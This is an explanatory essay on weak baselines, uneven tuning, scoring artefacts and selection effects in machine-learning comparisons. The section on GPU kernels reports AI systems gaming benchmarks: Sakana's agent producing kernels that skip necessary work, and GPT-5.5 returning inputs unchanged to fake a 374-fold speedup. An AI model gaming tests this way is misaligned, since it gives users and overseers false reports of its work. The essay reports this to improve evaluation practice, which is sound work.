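Document retrieval systems rank documents by how well they match a query. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2019), the retrieval researcher Jimmy Lin complained that neural ranking methods were beating only poorly tuned rivals. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Lin co-wrote, collected the scores of 109 papers that had used the same test, a set of 249 queries from a 2004 contest. Eight of the 18 neural papers used a baseline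 worse than the contest's median entry. The best score in any of the 109 papers dated from 2009 and came from a non-neural method.

Yang and colleagues also had five neural models each reorder the results of a well-tuned keyword search. Only one made a significant difference, raising the average precision (a score that rewards putting relevant documents near the top) from 0.303 to 0.315. Gains over weak baselines often don't carry over to a strong system, because several new methods may exploit the same clue, which the strong system already uses. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that another group replicated the finding with more neural models and different software. Both studies gave the models little training data, and neural retrieval later pulled ahead.

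*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural methods for recommending items such as products and films. The researchers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat six of those. One simple method recommends what similar users liked. Another recommends the same popular items to everyone, and on one dataset its top five included the right product for 54% of users, compared with 42% for the neural method. The seventh neural method clearly beat the simple ones, but not always a well-tuned linear model. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

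Part of the problem was that researchers compared neural methods only with other neural methods. One of the seven always beat an older neural method that its developers had compared it with, but a simple baseline beat both in most cases.

Pruning makes a neural network smaller by removing some of its parameters. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 pruning papers and found that more than a quarter did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network design, so readers could rarely use the published results to compare the methods themselves. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented methods from the late 1980s.

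Blalock and colleagues confirmed that several pruning methods shrink a network substantially with little or no loss of accuracy, but they couldn't tell which method was best or how far the field had advanced in three decades. They also found that switching to a more efficient network design generally helped more than pruning. The strongest existing method for getting a small, accurate network may therefore not be a pruning method.

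### Graph networks against a greedy algorithm

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. The maximum independent set problem is to choose as many nodes as possible without choosing two that share an edge. The maximum cut problem is to split the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Both problems are NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a fast algorithm that always gives the best answer, and they compete to find good approximations.

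Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, tackled these problems with a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly updates its own numbers using those of its neighbours. The network gives each node i a probability p_i of being chosen. For the independent set, training minimises

−Σ p_i + P × Σ p_i p_j,

where the first sum covers all nodes and the second covers all pairs joined by an edge. The first term rewards choosing nodes, and the second, weighted by P, penalises choosing neighbours. Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 at the end gives an answer. Schuetz and colleagues concluded that the network "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and could handle millions of variables.

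For the independent set problem, the graph neural network had been compared with an algorithm so slow that the results stopped at 500 nodes. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared it with an extremely simple greedy algorithm, which adds the node with the fewest neighbours to the set, removes that node and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until no nodes are left. On graphs where every node had five neighbours, the greedy algorithm found sets 6% larger than the network's. At a million nodes, it was more than 10,000 times faster, running on a laptop. They regard this algorithm as the minimum that any new method should beat, since other classical methods come within about 1% of the theoretical optimum. They also argue that these graphs are easy, and that the hard cases probably begin above 16 neighbours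 per node.

The maximum cut results looked impressive partly because of how Schuetz and colleagues plotted them. If every node has three neighbours, a graph of n nodes has 1.5n edges, and a random split cuts half of them, or 0.75n. The network cut about 1.28n. *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (Boettcher, 2022) measured only the part above chance. On that scale, the network fell more than 15% short of the optimum physicists had calculated. A basic search that moves a node to the other side whenever this improves the cut did almost as well as the network, and a slightly longer local search came within about 6% of the optimum.

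Schuetz and colleagues answered both criticisms. In *Reply to: Inability of a graph neural network heuristic...* (2023), they replaced one component of the network and raised its cuts to about 1.337n edges. This was 4.5% more than before and increased its margin over a random cut by about 11%. They acknowledged that Boettcher's longer search was still about 2% better on these graphs. In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms...* (2023), they made the same replacement and raised the penalty P from 2 to 10. The network then matched the greedy algorithm on graphs with three neighbours per node but still did slightly worse on graphs with five.

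They also argued that the critics had singled out sparse graphs, on which greedy algorithms are bound to do well, and that their own method was general and had shown promise on denser graphs. They had replaced a slow final check, and the network's running time now grew only as n^0.8, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy algorithm. This scales better, but at these rates a method that starts 1,000 times slower would catch up only once the graph had grown nearly 400 million times larger.

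The original paper's large-scale tests were mostly on sparse graphs, so its claim to match or beat existing solvers was too strong at that scale. Other AI methods have since done badly on denser graphs. In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) compared six of them, including diffusion models and reinforcement learning, with KaMIS, a classical solver for independent sets. KaMIS ran on one processor thread for at most 24 hours, while the AI methods ran on powerful graphics processors for up to 96 hours. On random graphs with 3,000 nodes and an average of 100 neighbours per node, KaMIS found sets of 201.5 nodes on average. The closest AI method averaged 200.4, the four that learn from training graphs averaged between 171.4 and 194.1, and the greedy algorithm averaged 183.6. The gap generally widened as graphs became larger or denser.

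Wu and colleagues examined why one learned method barely improved on the greedy algorithm. They ordered the nodes it had chosen and found that it was largely picking those with the fewest neighbours, as the greedy algorithm does. Nearly every method did about equally well on the real-world graphs they tested, so a researcher who used only those graphs could not have told a good method from a simple one.

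In *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut*, Nath and Kuhnle (2024) found that several learned methods lost to a naive greedy algorithm, and that only one consistently beat tabu search, a simple general-purpose search. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), including Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, tested two related problems. One was satisfiability, in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. With four variables in each condition, the best graph network solved 67% of the solvable problems, and the best classical method solved 95%.

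The other problem was colouring a graph so that no two neighbouring nodes share a colour. On graphs with up to 256 nodes and three colours, a network of the type that Schuetz and colleagues introduced solved 92% of the problems. Simulated annealing, a classical search that accepts some bad moves early on and fewer later, solved slightly fewer, while a different local search solved nearly all. So four years after the original dispute, graph networks could beat some good classical methods on the easier problems, but not the best one. They also did worse on graphs larger than those they were trained on.

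### Gene prediction and graph learning

Several groups have trained large models on data from millions of cells to predict how a cell responds when biologists alter its genes. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models. In one experiment, which involved predicting the effect of activating two genes together, none of the models beat a baseline that added up the effects of activating each gene alone. That baseline ignores any interaction between the genes, and predicting those interactions is the main thing a more complex model could contribute.

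Two audits from late 2026 suggest that weak comparisons are still common in graph learning. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method's score was significantly lower than a score another paper had already published for that method on the same dataset. In 38.5% of cases, using the better score would have closed at least half the gap between that method and the best known result.

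The 67.1% figure probably overstates the problem. A paper counts if a single entry is too low, and many papers have dozens of entries. The extraction can also mix up results from different test procedures, and Ritzert treated any difference as significant when neither paper gave a margin of error. Even so, the rates were lower on some datasets that already had a public leaderboard, which suggests that researchers use better baselines when the scores are easy to find.

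Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, ran new baselines instead of collecting old scores. The task was to classify items in a network using their text and links, for example to find the subject of a scientific paper from its words and citations. Three recent studies had used large language models for this. Podstawski used a method that counts words, fits a linear model, and then adjusts each prediction using the item's neighbours. Podstawski tuned each baseline for 50 rounds and chose the settings on validation data separate from the test data.

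Podstawski compared this cheap method with whichever language-model method scored highest on each of 24 tasks, which is a demanding test. The cheap method trailed by a median of 2.3 percentage points, and it was within three points or ahead on 15 tasks. But the language models were significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks that allowed a statistical test, and they led by more than 10 points on data from Reddit. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that the language models offer a real gain on many of these tasks, though often a small one for the extra cost.

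### When the reanalysis is unfair

Critics also have to choose datasets, settings and budgets, and they may be as keen to find a failure as the original researchers were to find a success. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 configurations of each simple recommender on each dataset, but mostly ran the neural methods with their published settings. They considered this fair because the original researchers had chosen those settings for the same data. Still, this difference in tuning may have tilted the results slightly towards the simple methods.

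Wu and colleagues mostly used default settings and acknowledge that one of the AI methods might do better with a more extensive search. They also left out very large, very sparse graphs. The developers of another method had reported beating KaMIS on such graphs, although an independent test had found the two about equal. McGreivy and Hakim took the useful step of contacting the researchers behind every article they had judged. They received 15 replies, covering 23 articles, and six of the replies disagreed with them. They changed six verdicts and one of their ten re-runs.

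The code behind a comparison can also contain simple mistakes. Podstawski examined the code for another critique, which had concluded that on Cora, a popular citation dataset, the links alone were enough to classify papers by subject and the text added little. The code took the texts from one file and the subject labels from another that listed the papers in a different order, so most texts had the wrong paper's label. When Podstawski reproduced the error, a simple text model scored 29%, about the same as always guessing the most common subject. With the right labels, it scored 81%. Podstawski couldn't establish whether the published result came from this version of the code.

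The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns chip design. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that uses reinforcement learning to arrange the large blocks on a chip. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts, and Google used it to design its own AI chips.

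Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the parts of the system that Google hadn't released and tested it on publicly available designs. Simulated annealing, human experts and a commercial tool often did better. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argued that Google had withheld important steps and most of the data needed to check its original paper. Markov also argued that the evidence shows Google's system is worse and slower than the existing alternatives.

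Google's researchers say the critics never ran their method. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean object that Cheng and colleagues skipped pretraining, in which the system learns from earlier chips. They add that the critics used one-twentieth as many processes to gather training experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on designs unlike modern chips. They also point to Google's continued use of the system and note that Markov works for a company that sells chip-design software. Cheng and colleagues had trained from scratch because Google hadn't released a pretrained model at the time.

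If pretraining is part of the method, a test without it may underestimate the method, even if the critics had good reasons for leaving it out. But Google's use of the layouts shows only that they were good enough to manufacture, not that simulated annealing or a commercial tool would have done worse on the same chips. A test that could settle the matter would run the fully pretrained system and well-tuned rivals on the same modern chips, with budgets both sides had agreed on in advance. Outsiders would find that hard to arrange, because companies rarely publish the designs of their newest chips.

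## Equalising compute, tuning and data

A new training method can beat a strong baseline just because its developers trained their model for longer, used better text, or tuned the new method's settings for weeks and the baseline's for only an afternoon. The uneven tuning can be unintentional, because people run a new method dozens of times while getting it to work, and every run is also a chance to improve its settings.

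### Converting a gain into compute

The compute-equivalent gain puts different kinds of improvement on one scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of compute instead of a single number. If the old method uses compute C, the gain is

f(C) = C / C_new,

where C_new is the compute the new method needs to match the old method's performance. A gain of 2 means that the new method does the job with half the compute.

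Two training runs rarely end at exactly the same loss, so researchers usually fit a curve to the old method's results and read the gain off it. For a model of fixed size, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, used

loss = αD^(−B) + β,

where D is the number of training tokens, β is the loss that the model would approach with unlimited text, and α and B set the shape of the curve. Compute is proportional to D when the model's size is fixed, so a ratio of tokens is also a ratio of compute.

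Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old method's loss is 2.9 + D^(−1/2), where D is the number of training tokens in billions. With four billion tokens, the old method reaches a loss of 3.40 and a new method reaches 3.35. For the old method to reach 3.35, D^(−1/2) must equal 0.45, which takes 4.94 billion tokens, so the gain is 4.94/4, or about 1.23. Now suppose the researchers had tuned the old method slightly worse, so that its loss was 0.05 higher everywhere. It would then need 6.25 billion tokens to reach 3.35, and the gain would appear to be 1.56. Raising the baseline's loss by about 1.5% would therefore more than double the apparent saving, from 0.94 billion tokens to 2.25 billion.

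### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and the developers of its rivals have typically claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over it. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten of these rivals on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

Several earlier studies had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model during training. On a model of about 100 million parameters, this made AdamW up to twice as fast, matching the speedup that had been claimed for most of its rivals.

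Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, works best at about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW and about 0.6 for another, Lion. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they predicted those models' best settings with formulas fitted to results from the smaller models. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

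No rival optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a tuned AdamW. The largest gains came on the smallest models, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, their lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results. AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon, one of the strongest rivals, 66.98%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. These speedups are also measured in tokens instead of time, and the best rivals take up to 10% longer per step even when well implemented, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain.

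This is good evidence that the original claims were too high, but weaker evidence that the new optimizers are useless at commercial scale. The gains grew when the models trained on more text per parameter, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, chose a variant of Muon. Another study from the same month, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), ranked two AdamW-like methods above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the most thorough tuning in the other study used 100,000 or fewer. Larger batches suit teams with more processors, so the best optimizer may depend on how many processors a team has.

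The comparison also has to be made at the end of training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once as the rate falls, so a method that is ahead halfway through may finish behind.

### Understated starting scores

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then makes its successful responses more likely. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported better reasoning from methods of this kind, including some in which the rewards were random. Most of the papers gave the model a score before training that was well below the score its developers or standardised tests had found. In several, even the score after training was below that earlier finding.

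The causes were mundane details of how the models were tested. Some researchers had used unsuitable sampling settings or a tight limit on answer length. Others had left out worked examples showing the model how to present its answer, or had used software that missed correct answers in an unexpected format. Training can fix all of these problems by teaching the model to suit the test, but a better prompt can also fix them with almost no resources.

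One of the papers reported that random rewards raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while correct rewards raised it by 28.8. The paper's starting score was about 49%, but the same model had scored about 64% on a standardised test. Measured from 64%, the gains would be only about 6 and 14 points. However, the standardised test might also have raised the trained models' scores, which would make the gains larger. Chandak and colleagues couldn't check this because the trained models weren't public, so their analysis doesn't establish how large the true gains were or rule them out.

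Unequal data may explain some of the remaining gain. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a Qwen model that saw only the first 40% of a MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest word for word, and then solved it. A Llama model given the same opening could not. If Qwen had already seen the test, training may only have made it better at recalling the answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link such surprising results to how well a model already suits the task, so a result on a single family of models should count for much less.

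People can also credit a new architecture with gains that came from its training recipe. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, released in 2025, has only 27 million parameters but did unusually well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Its developers emphasised its design, in which a slow module guides a fast one. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, replaced this design with an ordinary transformer of similar size and kept the rest of the system. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of the original model, without any tuning of its own. Much more of the performance came from a loop that repeatedly refined the model's answer, and from training on the example pairs that accompany the test puzzles.

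### Faster GPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one computation on a graphics processor (GPU). Language models can write kernels, and KernelBench, a set of 250 problems, measures how fast those kernels run compared with PyTorch, the standard software. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Sakana AI that repeatedly rewrote kernels and kept the fastest. On 200 of the problems, its kernels appeared to be 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch on average. Some of them skipped necessary work in ways the tests didn't catch, which produced false speedups of 50 to 120 times. After Lange and colleagues removed the problems with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times.

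Better problems and checks caused that fall, while the baseline stayed the same. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of a bad baseline, in which one AI-written kernel was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but only 2.03 times as fast as the version from which the search started. Chen also found that the same change of settings produced a 1.17-fold speedup on one machine and almost none on another machine of the same model, so equal resources should include the same physical machine.

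Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, measured both problems together. They turned on TF32, a one-line setting that lets PyTorch multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. They also tested each kernel on larger, smaller and negative inputs. The original tests used only positive numbers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exploited this on a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its kernel returned the input unchanged and appeared 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

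With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On problems that combine several operations, the faster baseline lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it further to 0.85. On single operations, the extra inputs alone lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17. More than a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also used more memory than PyTorch, which a speed comparison can miss.

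GPT-5.5's kernels still beat PyTorch on about half of the problems, and a user could keep only the faster ones. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model five independent tries with no feedback. Lange and colleagues built a system that tests and revises its kernels, and it reached speedups of up to 2.5 times on their own stricter benchmark. The corrected average is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do when it can test and revise its work.

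### New ability or fewer attempts

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds any ability at all, even when its gains are real. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning, and let both make many attempts. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance on each attempt is p, the probability of solving a problem is

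pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. It solves 2% of problems when allowed one attempt at each, but about 92% when allowed 128. Training then produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores higher with one attempt (60% against 2%) but lower with 128 (60% against about 92%). Training has made the model reliable on some problems but unable to solve others that the base model sometimes solved.

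Yue and colleagues found this pattern, in a less extreme form, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models scored higher with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score at 256 attempts fell.

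A model can sometimes guess a numerical answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems. On one test, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where guesses rarely pass the tests. The base models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the training had selected from solutions the base models could already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, instead raised the score at every number of attempts.

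Replies to this work have challenged both the measure and the training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues that training improves the reasoning itself, which scoring only final answers can miss. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a method called ProRL, which trains for much longer while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Its developers reported solutions that the base model did not produce through sampling alone, with the largest gains on problems where the base model had done poorly. Another method, which gives extra reward for correct but unlikely solutions, widened the range of theorems a model could prove. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026)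 claims that a suitable curriculum can also take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result. Size may also matter, and they mostly tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tu and colleagues compared pairs of models on the factual questions that both models in a pair attempted. At 32 billion parameters, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 17.1%, against 17.4% for an ordinary one. The far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.6%, against 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning training. These pairs differ in more than size, so the comparison is only suggestive. OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o3, which owed much to reinforcement learning, is a stronger example, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would do with hundreds of attempts.

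Whether a gain is a capability advance or a reframing depends on the claim. A single-attempt gain from 26.1% to 42.5% with the same inference compute is a capability advance, because making 256 attempts takes 256 times as much compute and somebody still has to recognise the correct answer. Describing the gain as a new ability to solve problems would be a reframing if the base model could already solve them in a few dozen attempts.

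The distinction also fades as tasks get longer. A base model with a 90% chance of getting each step right would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raised the chance to 99% per step, it would succeed more than a third of the time. In a sense the base model could already do the task, but too rarely to be useful.

### Why gains depend on scale

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but together the improvements were worth only a factor of 7.9, because some of them overlap. Even after adding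 published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

They found that most of the missing gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. The larger was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. To reach a fairly high loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a lower loss, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the training compute for 2023 on the trend among notable models, the gain was about 352-fold. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which added a factor of 3.7. All the improvements together gave a 3,360-fold gain, and these two accounted for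 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The arithmetic behind a growing gain is simple. Suppose that the part of the loss a method can still reduce falls as aC^(−s) for the old method and bC^(−t) for the new one. Setting the two equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/t) × C^(1 − s/t).

If s and t are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If t is larger than s, meaning the new method's loss falls faster, the gain grows with scale. With s = 0.08 and t = 0.10, it grows by a factor of about 2.5 for every hundredfold increase in compute. If t is smaller than s, the gain shrinks until the new method does worse than the old one, as Wen and colleagues predicted for Muon.

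Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. It is sensitive to the LSTM's slope, and few researchers have tuned LSTMs at scale. The two changes still explained most of the total when the gap between the slopes was 25% larger or smaller, so the conclusion that scale-dependent changes dominated is more reliable than the exact factor.

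The choice of baseline also affects the apparent rate of progress. One example is a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% would be predicting better algorithms when the developers were only buying more compute.

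A useful test is to repeat the comparison at three or more model sizes, each several times larger than the last. Two sizes aren't enough to check a trend, because any two points fit a straight line. The testers should tune both methods at each size, or tune them at the smaller sizes and check the predicted settings at the largest, as Wen and colleagues did. They should also run all training to completion and vary the amount of text per parameter separately from model size. If the gain stays level, a forecaster can reasonably assume it will hold for somewhat larger models. If it falls towards 1 (no gain), as it did with the optimizers, the forecaster should expect little from it at commercial scale.

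A gain that grows with scale is easy to miss because the method may look unremarkable, or even worse than the old one, on small models. Rejecting an idea after one small experiment can therefore be as serious a mistake as accepting one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

### Spending at run time

Models also use compute after training, whenever they answer a question. Reasoning models can produce thousands of tokens before answering, and an AI agent can work on a task for hours. A new model may therefore beat an old one because it is more capable, because it uses more compute, or both.

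Testers can separate these by running both models at several compute budgets and plotting score against compute used. Counting tokens isn't enough, because a larger model uses more compute per token. If the new model scores higher at every budget, it is better at the task. If the curves coincide up to the largest budget the old model was given, the new model's higher score came from extra compute. Often the old model's curve levels off while the new one's keeps rising. This is a real advance, because the new model can use extra compute that wouldn't help the old one, but users benefit only when they run it at the larger budget.

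Rising costs can also mean that models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. Suppose an old model does a one-hour task for $3 when a person would charge $100, and a new model does a four-hour task for $12 when a person would charge $400. The cost has quadrupled but is still 3% of the human price, so developers could repeat that kind of progress many times. If the new model had cost $120, or 30% of the human price, its success might owe much to a tenfold increase in relative spending. A second tenfold increase would make it three times as expensive as a person.

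Redwood Research suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrated the idea with made-up data, so they weren't evidence, but METR's public results offer some support. When models succeeded on tasks close to their own 50% time horizon, the cost was typically about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from one leading model to the next. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months, much as it did without a cap.

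Those figures use estimated prices and come mostly from successful attempts, which tend to cost less. The philosopher Toby Ord used other METR data to argue that the hourly cost of AI work was rising steeply. He divided the largest budget a model could use on any task by the model's time horizon. That budget has to cover tasks much longer than the horizon, so the method probably overstates the hourly cost.

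The answer may also differ between benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per question. Larger tasks can't explain the increase in spending, because the questions stay the same size. Forecasters should be more cautious about extrapolating gains on a test like that than gains in time horizon at a constant fraction of human cost.

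## Checking what the score measures

Even when both methods get the same access, tuning and compute, a comparison can mislead because the score may not measure the ability that matters. For example, the scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden, or a model may have seen the answers during training.

### Smooth progress and sudden scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

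Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, its chance of getting an answer of L tokens exactly right is

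exact-match accuracy = p^L.

For a 20-token answer, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes six wrong tokens from an average 20-token answer, but the exact-match score stays close to zero. The score then rises by 70 points between 0.90 and 0.99, although that improvement removes fewer than two wrong tokens per answer. On a test with only 50 questions, the model at 0.80 would more often than not get none exactly right, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether.

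Real models followed the predicted pattern, even though their errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. On multiplication and addition problems, models from the GPT-3 family seemed to improve suddenly under exact match. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. On a larger set of problems, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model ranks the right option highest and no marks otherwise.

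However, an all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters in practice. A bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, so someone who needs the whole number benefits greatly when a model's accuracy per digit rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. If the correct sum is 10,000, an answer of 90,000 has only one wrong digit but is off by 80,000, while 9,999 shares no digits with the correct answer but is off by only 1. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions for similar reasons whether counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic skill.

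*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a related objection to the Brier score, another smooth measure, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any of four options. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of a quarter scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model's probabilities depend on the question. The paper also found that some abilities still appeared abruptly under continuous measures once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

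More recent work also found sudden changes that harsh scoring can't explain. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random starting points. It scored them by their largest loss on any token of the answer, which is a measure with no threshold. The results still fell into separate clusters. If developers train only one model of each size, an apparent jump between sizes may therefore be partly luck. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures jumped at the same point in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden abilities but not all. Much of this evidence comes from small models, so it doesn't establish how common real jumps are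 in large ones.

When a score jumps, a forecaster can ask for a smoother score on the same answers and for a test with more questions. If the smoother score shows steady progress, calling the jump a new ability is a reframing, and the smoother score is better to extrapolate. Suppose the error rate per token has halved from 10% to 5% between two models. If it halves again, the next model will have an error rate of 2.5% and an exact-match score of about 0.60 on 20-token answers.

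### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a team tests 20 equally good variants of a model, and chance spreads their scores with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 1.9 points above the average, compared with 1.2 points for five variants and 2.5 for 100. If the team reports only the highest score, it will announce a gain even though no variant is better than the others.

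A spread of one point is small. If a model gets about half of 500 questions right, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the errors of 20 variants were independent, the best variant would score 4.2 points above the average by chance. Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, which makes this gap smaller.

Usually some variants really are better, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality and chance each have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 variants scores about 2.6 points above the average, and on average half of that lead remains when the variants are tested on new questions. Real differences are often small near the top of a leaderboard. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Oh found that comparisons among the top ten models failed the basic checks of superiority more often than comparisons across a wider range of models.

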